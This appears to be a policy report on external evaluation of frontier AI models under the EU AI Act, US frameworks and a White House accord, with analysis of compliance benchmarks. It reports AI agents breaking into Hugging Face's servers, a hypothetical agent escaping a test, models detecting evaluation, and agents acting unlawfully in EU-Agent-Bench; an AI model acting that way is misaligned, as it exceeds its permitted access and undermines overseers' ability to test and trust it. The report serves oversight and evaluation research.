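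The second exception is reasonable, because few organisations can test for biological weapons risk and keep the results secure. But Appendix 3.5 does not specify how early the search must start or what terms the company must offer. If a company opened its call for evaluators six weeks before launch and offered a very low fee, every qualified evaluator might decline. The AI Office could discourage this by asking to see the terms of the call and the evaluators' reasons for refusing.

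Evaluators who accept must get adequate access, information, time and computing power, to the same standards as the company's own testers. The company may not store or analyse their prompts or the model's answers without permission.

The Model Report must describe the access and resources the evaluators received, and whether and how their input affected the decision to release the model. The company can instead arrange for the evaluators to describe their access directly to the AI Office. This is better because an evaluator who had too little time is more likely than the company to say so.

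### Testing after release

Under Measure 3.5, signatories must also give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to models already on the market, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer". The evaluators get the most capable version on sale, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the written reasoning of both where it is available. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. Although free access does not cover salaries, it helps university researchers who could not afford thousands of test runs.

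The company may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission. It also may not sue evaluators or cut off their access because of their tests or what they publish, as long as they do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data or endanger the public. Since these conditions cover only intentional acts, an evaluator whose AI agent accidentally escaped from a test would not automatically lose protection. To keep this protection, evaluators must also follow the company's published procedure for disclosing weaknesses and must not use their findings as a threat.

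The company can't use that procedure to delay publication beyond 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk. An evaluator that sent its findings on Monday 7 September could normally publish by Monday 19 October. Those six weeks give the company time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it.

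The Code sets no such limit for evaluators who test a model before release. Signatories must include any available reports from these evaluators in the Model Report and let the evaluators control the publication of their findings, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A company could therefore offer early access only if it can approve anything the evaluator publishes. These evaluators' findings could change the decision to release the model, so a veto over publishing them does more harm than a veto over publishing the results of later tests would.

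### Two tests of independence

The Code's glossary defines an evaluator as "independent external" if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory or its subsidiaries and associates. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control.

The definition does not rule out payment or specify how much money creates dependence. If an evaluation firm earned €2.4 million of its €4 million yearly income from the company it was evaluating, it would clearly depend on that company. If the company paid only €100,000, the firm could afford to lose the contract and would probably meet the definition.

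The European Commission applies a broader test to the experts it appoints for its own evaluations. It considers whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider. It also looks at the expert's contracts with the provider under evaluation or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. It considers earlier appointments by the Commission too, presumably because an expert could come to depend on work from the Commission. None of these factors automatically disqualifies an expert. The provider can object to an appointment, and the Commission can end it if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence.

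The table gives the likely result for several kinds of evaluator.

| Evaluator | The Code's test | The Commission's test |
|---|---|---|
| University group that has never worked with a developer | Pass | Pass |
| METR, testing an OpenAI model | Probably pass, if it does not rely on OpenAI's money | Uncertain; recent agreements with any developer would count |
| CAISI, testing an American model | Probably pass, as part of a government agency | Uncertain; its testing agreements might count as contracts |
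| Firm that a developer pays for its time | Depends on how much of its income comes from that developer | Uncertain; the contract would count |
| Microsoft's red team, testing an OpenAI model | Doubtful, because of the companies' financial ties | Fail, because Microsoft is itself a provider |

The Commission's test is better at detecting conflicts of interest than the Code's definition, which covers only ties to the signatory. An evaluator that harshly criticised one developer might lose work from the others, and the Code's definition misses this. But if the Commission disqualified evaluators for any recent contract, it would exclude most people who have tested a frontier model before release. It would do better to treat a large fee as a serious problem and an unpaid confidentiality agreement as a minor one.

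### What evaluators received in practice

The Future of Life Institute compared how eight developers used outside evaluators for models from 2025. It found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The table covers the other five developers, which all reported some outside testing.

| Model | Evaluators named | Deepest access | Longest continuous access before release | Publication |
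|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception | Versions from before release | Not listed | After company review, with possible redactions |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Nine, including METR, AISI and CAISI | Helpful-only or base version | Two to three weeks | Company approval needed for tests before release |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | None | Filters switched off | Three to five weeks | Google's staff wrote the reports |
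| Grok 4 (xAI) | None | Helpful-only or base version | More than five weeks | After company review, with possible redactions |
| GLM-4.6 (Z.ai) | An academy under a Chinese ministry | Helpful-only or base version | Not listed | No approval needed after release |

Much of this information comes from the companies' own survey answers. Some of the models were also released before the AI Act's duties began in August 2025, so the table is more useful as a baseline than as a check on compliance.

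The Code gives 20 business days, or four weeks, as an example of how long evaluators should have. None of OpenAI's evaluators had that long without a break, although they had deep access to the model. Anthropic gave AISI an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025 and released the model a week later. xAI reported giving its evaluators the most time but did not name them, so nobody outside the company can judge whether they were qualified or independent.

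Evaluations for sabotage or loss of control are most useful before a company's staff begin using a model widely, because employees may give it access to sensitive systems. Outside testers finished their work on GPT-5 when OpenAI's staff were already using the model widely. xAI and Z.ai reported finishing outside testing before broad internal use.

The terms of publication also affect what readers can learn. OpenAI let METR publish its full report on GPT-5 but had the final say over which excerpts from evaluators' reports appeared in its own system card. Google DeepMind paid its evaluators, let them choose their methods, and had its own experts rate the severity of the findings. Readers of Google's report could not tell whether the evaluators agreed with those ratings.

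In 2026, limited time and access still restricted what outside evaluators could conclude. METR had 10 business days for its own tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 and called its assessment preliminary. It might not have had time to discover any errors in the benchmark scores it got from Anthropic.

Early access to Claude Mythos 5.2 let AISI find out how often the model suspected it was being tested, but not how it would behave when it didn't. To learn that, evaluators would need access to the model's internal activity or records of its ordinary use, not just more days of the same testing.

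After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Such an investigation depends heavily on what the company's employees can explain, and METR's contact with OpenAI's employees later became part of a dispute.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In an open letter on 8 October, the three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied mishandling sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

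*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals "were about safety concerns or speaking out".

Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no further details. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

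The public evidence does not show which account is right, because OpenAI has not specified what information it objected to. A developer has good reasons to control what its staff share, but evaluators need employees to tell them when a test used the wrong version of a model or a log is incomplete. The researchers feared that the company's communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. If so, future evaluators could learn less at OpenAI even with the same formal access.

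The ban on retaliation in Measure 3.5 protects outside evaluators such as METR, but not the employees who talk to them. EU whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, but neither side describes the conversations with METR as reports of breaches. A developer could avoid many such disputes by agreeing with the evaluator in writing, before work begins, on what staff may share and who decides in doubtful cases.

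### CAISI's voluntary agreements

In the United States, government testing of frontier models before release depends on the developers' consent. In March 2026, NIST listed three memoranda of understanding between CAISI and frontier developers. The memoranda give CAISI privileged access to models before and after release and waive the terms of service so that its staff can try to jailbreak the models and look for security flaws. CAISI shares the results confidentially with the developers so that they can improve their safeguards.

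CAISI also has research agreements with organisations including METR, RAND and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks. These agreements can give CAISI access to private benchmarks, which developers cannot train on. CAISI leads a task force of security, energy and health agencies, which can supply expertise and classified knowledge that a private evaluator would lack.

Under the White House's AI Action Plan, CAISI is to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models as appropriate. It has reported on DeepSeek's models and, with AISI, on Kimi K3. Its findings on American models, by contrast, may reach the public only through the developer's system card.

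CAISI does not depend on developers for money, but it is not neutral between countries, since its stated aims include encouraging other countries to adopt American AI. This does not make its measurements wrong, and its joint work with the British institute offers some reassurance. But its comparisons of American and Chinese models deserve more weight if it publishes enough detail for others to repeat them.

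### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of oversight:

- **Controls:** the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and prevents unintended hacking.
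- **Internal team:** its staff check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- **External auditor or evaluator:** an independent outsider assesses whether the controls work.
- **Board committee:** independent directors receive reports from both the internal team and the outsider.

In December, the six companies agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December. The accord is voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They may also have little to audit at first, because the companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their controls in place.

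An audit under the accord would also have a different purpose from an evaluation under Appendix 3.5. An auditor could confirm that a company runs its hacking test before every release and acts on the results, without checking whether the test draws out the model's full ability. The accord allows companies to hire an "evaluator" instead of an auditor, so some may commission tests of their models.

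Neither Mascellino's summary of the two-page accord nor Stan's list of deadlines mentions NIST guidance. The companies agreed instead to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. An auditor could still use NIST's drafts on benchmark testing, but a company could choose an auditor who did not.

The accord could still extend outside scrutiny to companies that the Code does not cover. Meta declined to sign the Code but has now agreed to hire an external auditor. Under the accord, the auditors' reports go to the board, so how much the public learns will depend on what the companies choose to release.

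### When the developer chooses the evaluator

Under both the Code and the accord, the company appoints its outside evaluator and often pays for the work. Even an unpaid evaluator has something to lose, because the developer can give early access to its next model to someone else. An evaluator influenced by this might, without falsifying anything, describe an ambiguous result more gently or accept 10 days of testing when it needed 20.

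The company can also benefit from its choice of evaluator without influencing anyone. Suppose two honest firms offer to run 250 hacking tasks on the invented company's model. The first, using basic tools, would find that the model solves 30 per cent of the tasks, while the second, using better tools, would find 45 per cent. The company's next risk tier begins at 50 per cent. If it takes the upper end of each 95 per cent interval and adds 8 points for later improvements, as before, the results rise to about 44 and 59 per cent. Only the second reaches the next tier, so hiring the first firm gives the company an argument against stricter safeguards. The firm would still pass both tests of independence, since it has no improper ties to the company.

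One remedy is for the AI Office, instead of the developer, to choose each model's evaluator and pay it from a common fund that developers pay into. The Office could start from the standing list of experts that the Commission may already keep for its own evaluations. Assigning an evaluator would take the Office's small staff much less time than testing the model. The main obstacle is the supply of evaluators. If only three organisations can test for a particular risk, and two of them have recently worked for the developer, the Office has little choice. It would also need to match evaluators to risks, because an assigned evaluator with weak tools would be no better than one the company chose.

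Government institutes do not rely on payment from the companies they evaluate, but they often depend on those companies to grant access voluntarily, and they may have political aims. Companies could also let outside monitors work inside them for long periods. The three dismissed researchers urged OpenAI to keep a promise to do this. Such monitors could see how a company behaves between releases, though they might become less critical as they got to know its staff.

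Disclosure would be the easiest reform to introduce. Every outside report could briefly state who chose the evaluator, what it was paid, which versions it tested, how many days it had and whether the developer could change or block the text. Readers would know to be cautious about a favourable report from a firm that had five days and needed the developer's approval to publish. Disclosure would not remove the developer's influence, so for the most capable models the EU should combine it with assigned evaluators. For these models, it should also extend the 30-day limit on publication delays to pre-release tests, with the period starting no earlier than the launch.

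## Turning legal requirements into test suites

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) explains that the AI Act deliberately leaves technical detail to standards, as other EU product laws do. With most of those standards unfinished, research groups have built their own test suites that turn the Act's broad requirements into tasks and scores.

The first large test suite built from legal requirements was COMPL-AI, released in October 2024 by the university ETH Zurich, the research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) derived 18 technical requirements from the Act and found public benchmarks for 12 of them.

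### From an article to a score

The table shows how they got from the Act's text to a score for two of the requirements.

| Step | Robustness | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the provision | Article 15: a high-risk system must withstand errors and inconsistencies | Article 13: deployers must be able to interpret a high-risk system's output |
| Name a measurable property | Whether performance holds up when the input changes slightly | Whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right |
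| Choose tasks | Exam questions with spelling errors, dialect or new wording, and four other tests | Trivia and reasoning questions |
| Aggregate | Average the test results | Average the test results |

The Act does not settle any of these choices. Guldimann and colleagues thought that tools for looking inside large models were too limited to test interpretability directly, so they instead measured how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Answers given with 80 per cent confidence should be right about 80 per cent of the time. This measure would help a recruiter decide how far to trust a CV-screening tool, but it would not explain why the tool rejected someone.

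The choice of tasks matters just as much, because a model that handles misspelt exam questions well may still handle misspelt CVs badly. COMPL-AI also tests only the model, so its scores don't reflect any filter or human reviewer in the finished product. The team found no credible test for two requirements, explainability and corrigibility (how easily people can correct a system's outcomes), and gave no score for either.

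Guldimann and colleagues put every result on a scale from 0 to 1 and took simple averages, because the Act does not rank its requirements. But an average lets a good copyright score make up for a bad fairness score, and meeting one legal duty does not excuse a provider from another. The grouping of results also affects how models rank. Yi-34B scored higher than Mixtral-8x7B when the results were averaged by ethical principle (0.75 to 0.74), but lower when they were averaged by technical requirement (0.68 to 0.69).

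They tested 12 models, all now old. Every model scored a perfect 1 on protecting personal data, because the test could not detect memorised data in any of them. The test relied on guesses about which personal details the developers had used in training. A customer who saw only the privacy score could easily conclude that a model was safe when the test was weak. Every model scored 0 on traceability, because none had a built-in watermark.

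More useful results came from 74 scenarios in which the models had to deny being human. Claude 3 Opus did so every time, but Yi-34B did so in only 36 per cent of cases. ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI's *COMPL-AI* page lists 23 benchmarks "and growing", and has a public leaderboard.

### Adding a pass mark

COMPL-AI produces scores but does not determine which ones are good enough. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) proposes a formula for robustness:

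threshold = max(floor, claimed level − tolerated drop).

The claimed level comes from the provider's technical documentation, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or, eventually, a harmonised standard. Suppose the CV-screening company claims that 97 per cent of its tool's decisions stay the same when CVs contain spelling mistakes. If it tolerates a drop of 3 percentage points and the floor is 90 per cent, the threshold is 94 per cent.

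An inspector can dispute a specific number more easily than the word "appropriate". But a company that claimed only 92 per cent would have a threshold of 90, so companies can lower their threshold by claiming less. Only a floor on the threshold prevents this, and no harmonised standard for accuracy and robustness includes one yet.

The French bank BNP Paribas uses a dashboard based on COMPL-AI's requirements to help staff review language models. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery et al., 2026) describes the dashboard's colour bands, which change at scores of 40 and 70 out of 100, as policy choices rather than properties of the Act. The headline score combines cyber resilience (35 per cent of the weight), toxicity (25), privacy (20) and robustness (20). None of the four models tested reached the green band, though three would have if the weights were equal.

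| Model | Published weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67.0 | 70.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.4 | 71.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.4 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.9 | 65.1 |

All four models scored the same on two of the four components. They scored 1.000 on robustness because the dashboard used a simpler backup check, and 0.728 on privacy because that test scans a set of invented bank documents, not the model.

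Quériaux and colleagues also asked ten people to answer questions about a set of test results. They got 42 of 60 right with the dashboard and 27 of 60 with the raw files. However, only three of the ten could work out from the dashboard how many benchmarks had been run, compared with seven from the files. Nine of the ten were AI researchers, so the study is weak evidence of how well the tool would work for the compliance staff the bank built it for.

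### What popular benchmarks leave out

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) worked in the other direction, starting with existing benchmarks and checking how much of the EU Code they covered.

They reviewed the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used. They chose five of these and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions, for a total of 194,955 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, then matched each question to the Code's list of 13 capabilities and nine propensities, or behavioural tendencies, and one question could match several.

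| Capability or propensity | Matching questions |
|---|---|
| Hallucination (stating false information as fact) | About 105,000 |
| Discriminatory bias | About 56,000 |
| Unreliable performance | About 36,000 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
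| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |
| Collusion or conflict with other AI systems | 0 |

These totals give more weight to large benchmarks, so Prandi and colleagues also averaged the shares within each benchmark. On average, hallucination accounted for 61.6 per cent of the relevant questions and unreliable performance for 31.2 per cent.

Even the heavily covered risks are tested less thoroughly than they appear to be. Prandi and colleagues put the coverage of harmful manipulation at 88.2 per cent, but that figure includes questions on hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions, 0.3 per cent of the total, are about manipulation itself. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, where a wrong answer may only mean that the model doesn't know the subject.

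To check the matching, experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand. Gemini's agreement with them, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. These scores are good but mostly reflect the common categories. If only 17 of 194,955 questions concern weapons, a sample of 597 would probably contain none, so the experts could hardly check whether Gemini recognised such questions.

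Gemini matched 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam to a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and the same number to hallucination. This looks like a labelling error, since academic exam questions are unlikely to test for harmful intent.

Prandi and colleagues argue that the gaps are too large for such errors to explain. This is convincing for the zeros, because an exam question can't show whether a model would hide its actions from a supervisor. But the finding covers only six general benchmarks. The team left out coding benchmarks and acknowledged that companies also commission specialised tests, which are often confidential. A signatory that put only MMLU scores in its Model Report would have almost no evidence about loss of control, but it might have plenty if it also ran dedicated tests.

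### A public index of systemic risk

A year later, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) assembled benchmarks specifically for the Code's four mandatory risks. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, they tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks.

Each model received every item in its original form, then in several altered forms. Some alterations changed the wording, tone or framing, and another added a request to reconsider the answer. The last placed the item in an invented workplace, with documents, earlier messages and pressure to finish the task. The score excludes the original versions because models may have memorised them.

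Higher scores are safer. The average uses all the altered versions, while the worst case uses only the model's lowest score on each item.

| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.3 | 30.8 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.8 | 16.2 |

Gemma and Llama have the same average, but Llama's worst case is more than 14 points lower. An attacker can keep rephrasing a request until something works, so the worst case is the better guide to misuse risk.

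Some of the drop between the columns would happen even if the wording never changed. A model with a 90 per cent chance of answering safely each time has only a 59 per cent chance of answering safely five times in a row, if the answers are independent. To find out how much the rewording matters, a tester would also have to send the same wording five times.

Two language models marked the answers that needed judgement. They agreed with human markers about as well as the humans agreed with each other (kappa of 0.78 and 0.79, compared with 0.82 between humans). A person who compared 96 altered requests with the originals found that 83 per cent still tested the same harm. Only 67 per cent of the manipulation requests did, so the manipulation scores are less reliable.

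Users of the dashboard can also choose how much a model's general capability counts against it. With a safety score s, a capability score c and a weight w between 0 and 1, the result is

s<sup>1−w</sup> × (100 − c)<sup>w</sup>.

Suppose model A scores 80 for safety and 60 for capability, while model B scores 60 and 20. If w, the weight on capability, is 0, A wins by 80 to 60, but if w is 0.5, B wins by 69 to 57. Capability matters because a weaker model can do less damage when it obeys a criminal, but the Code doesn't specify a value for w.

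Emmerson and colleagues state that the index is not a complete measure of systemic risk or of legal compliance. Experts may disagree about which benchmarks fit which risk, coverage is uneven, and invented workplaces can't reproduce the full range of real ones. In a survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what the scores meant, but only 10 said they understood what the scores did not represent.

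The index also fits the Code poorly because, at its base setting, it measures how a model tends to behave. A refusal therefore raises the score even if it hides a dangerous capability that the Code requires signatories to elicit.

### Whether agents follow EU law

An AI agent can break the law without anyone asking it to. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tests for this with innocent requests that an agent could carry out either lawfully or unlawfully. The requests cover data protection, copyright, competition, consumer protection, discrimination and scientific misconduct. A program checks the agent's tool calls against a list of unlawful choices, each with a legal citation.

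The team wrote 60 requests by hand, expanded them to 600 and ran each one ten times on seven models. Gemini 2.5 Flash acted lawfully most often, in 55.3 per cent of the runs that counted, and Qwen3 14B least often, in 38.1 per cent. Putting the relevant legal text in Gemini's instructions made a negligible difference.

Because the 600 requests are variations on 60, they provide less information than 600 unrelated ones would. GPT-4.1 scored 49.5 per cent, with an ordinary 95 per cent interval of 46 to 53. Allowing for the related requests widens the interval to 40 to 59.

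Lichkovski and colleagues discarded any run in which the model did not use the necessary tool. In the worst category, only about 30 per cent of runs were kept, which they attribute to the lower quality of the expanded requests. A model also gets no credit for avoiding an unlawful act by not using the tool. The test covers only the agent's first response, and the models are more than a year old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. The method is still useful to a company that has to look for risks to fundamental rights, because it can find violations that a test of harmful requests would miss.

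### Whether a score can show compliance

None of these suites can establish that a product complies with the AI Act. For example, COMPL-AI tests whether a model admits to being an AI when asked, but Article 50 requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with one. Yi-34B scored 36 per cent on this test, yet a company could build a chatbot on it and probably comply by putting a permanent notice above the conversation. If another company used a model with a perfect score but gave its chatbot a woman's name and photograph, customers who didn't think to ask would not find out that it was an AI.

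Many of the Act's duties also concern what the provider does, such as setting a threshold before the test or keeping every report, and no benchmark can check that. The suites' developers mostly accept this limit. Guldimann and colleagues warn readers not to treat COMPL-AI's results as legally binding, and Quériaux and colleagues call their own scores technical proxies.

Supporters can reply that a test can be useful without proving compliance. A company that sees Yi-34B's score knows it needs the notice. Shared suites also make claims comparable. *MARLA* (2026) points out that if every company translates the law into its own tests, the results will be hard to compare across companies, sectors and member states. A buyer could learn more from two models' scores on the same imperfect test than from two companies' assurances that their models are robust.

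This reply is persuasive as long as people treat good scores as weaker evidence than bad ones. A bad score is a reason to ask the provider what it has done about the problem, whereas a good score may come from an easy test, as with COMPL-AI's privacy scores, or from training on the published questions. An authority could reasonably use such suites to decide which products to examine first, but it should not clear a product because of its scores.

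### The two frameworks side by side

A company that sells in Europe and the United States may want one set of tests to cover both the AI Act and the AI RMF. How far that works depends on what each framework calls for in a test.

| | AI Act: high-risk system | AI Act and Code: model with systemic risk | AI RMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the test | The system's accuracy, robustness, security and bias | The model's dangerous capabilities and tendencies, and its safeguards | Any AI system's trustworthiness, including safety, privacy and fairness |
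| Use considered | Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse | Scenarios of large-scale harm | Whatever context the organisation describes |
| Threshold | The provider sets it before the test | The signatory defines measurable risk tiers and a safety margin | The organisation decides how much risk to tolerate |
| Main readers | The provider, its customers and national authorities | The AI Office | The organisation itself, unless a law or contract gives others access |
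| Record | Signed and dated reports of all tests, with logs | Model Report with all relevant results and random samples | Documentation the organisation chooses to keep |

In all three columns, the organisation that runs the test also sets the pass mark. The frameworks differ more in who can challenge that mark. A national authority can tell a recruitment company that its pass mark is too low, and the AI Office can tell a model developer the same, but NIST has no such power.

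Sound methods can be used across columns. A confidence interval, for example, means the same thing in a Model Report as in a hospital's internal file. But thresholds can't be reused this way, because they are set to answer different questions. A recall of 0.90 may be good enough for screening CVs, but it isn't evidence of whether the language model inside the tool could help a hacker.

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found that only the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Their study excluded the United States and China. In the other 19 jurisdictions, a developer that reuses its EU evidence does so voluntarily or because a customer asked.

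### Reusing the CV-screening tool's record

Suppose an American employer wants the CV-screening tool and asks for evidence organised by the AI RMF. The company already has technical documentation for the AI Act, including the main result that the tool found 920 of 1,000 qualified applicants.

| AI RMF item | What the company can reuse | What it must add |
|---|---|---|
| Context (Map 1.1) | The tool's purpose, screening CVs for accounting jobs | How this employer will use it |
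| Risk tolerance (Map 1.5) | The 0.90 threshold and the reasons for it | The employer's own view of acceptable risk |
| Choice of metrics (Measure 1.1) | Recall and the share of unqualified applicants put forward | Risks that it could not measure |
| Assessors (Measure 1.3) | Names of the people who signed the reports | Whether any of them were independent of the tool's front-line developers |
| Test sets and tools (Measure 2.1) | Its description of the CVs and of who judged them | Little or nothing |
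| Performance (Measures 2.3 and 2.5) | The main result and its confidence interval | Results for applicants like the employer's |
| Security (Measure 2.7) | The test with hidden instructions in CVs | Little or nothing |
| Explanation and privacy (Measures 2.9 and 2.10) | Any relevant parts of the instructions for use | Whether recruiters understand the output, and whether the tool leaks applicants' data |
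| Fairness (Measure 2.11) | 88 of 100 disabled applicants found, which is inconclusive | Results for other groups relevant to the employer |
| Environmental impact (Measure 2.12) | Probably nothing | Energy used per CV |
| Quality of the metrics (Measure 2.13) | The reasons for choosing recall | Whether a high recall leads to good hires |

The company can reuse much of the paperwork, but it can't reuse the performance result as readily. If all 1,000 CVs came from European applicants, the company could keep its metric, formula and test plan, but it would have to rerun the test on American CVs.

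If the company relied on Article 4a to process its data on disabled applicants, the employer would get only the totals, because that article limits access to the data.

Going from the AI RMF to the AI Act takes more work. An organisation can follow NIST's guidance selectively, so its file might contain one good test and no record of four earlier ones. To sell a high-risk system in the EU, it would need reports and logs of all its tests, a threshold set in advance and a completed conformity assessment. Some of this evidence can't be reconstructed afterwards, so an American company that may later sell in Europe would benefit from dating its thresholds and keeping its failed tests from the start.

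### Published tables that match the provisions

Several groups have published tables that link tests to legal provisions, which could save companies some of this work. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) sorts tests into eight dimensions, such as safety, fairness and human oversight, and includes a table that matches these to the AI Act and the Code. For example, the table links safety to the duty in Article 55 to carry out adversarial testing.

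The table concentrates on Articles 51, 53, 55 and 56, which concern general-purpose models. It omits Articles 9 to 15, which contain the CV-screening company's main duties. The AI RMF gets a single paragraph, which matches parts of the framework to NIST's four functions, such as the catalogue of metrics to Measure. This mapping is accurate but too general to show the company which of its results fit Measure 2.3 and which fit Measure 2.11.

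Raza and colleagues also convert each result into a band from 0 to 4. For accuracy and similar rates, anything from 80 to 100 per cent gets the top band, "excellent". On this scale, the company's recall of 92 per cent overall and 88 per cent for disabled applicants would both be "excellent", even though 88 is below the company's own threshold of 90. A separate rule gives an agent the lowest safety band if at least 20 per cent of its actions are unsafe, so an agent with 19 per cent would get a higher band.

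The bands are defaults that evaluators can change, and Raza and colleagues acknowledge that the framework still needs testing in practice. Its reporting rules are better because they require a margin of error for every score, keep the eight dimensions separate and mark a missing test as "not applicable" instead of scoring it as zero. Anyone who combines the dimensions must declare the weights before scoring, so a company could not afterwards choose weights that put its model in the green band.

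*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) is a better starting point for the CV-screening company. It breaks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into smaller ones and links these to specific checks, drawing on recognised standards. Like COMPL-AI's mapping, it predates the 2026 amendments, so the company would need to compare it with the current text.

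Most such tables show where two provisions overlap. A company deciding whether it can reuse a test also needs to know where they differ, such as whether a test of the model must be repeated on the finished system, or whether a result needs a threshold set in advance. A column for these differences would keep a company from assuming that a test that satisfies one framework also satisfies the other.
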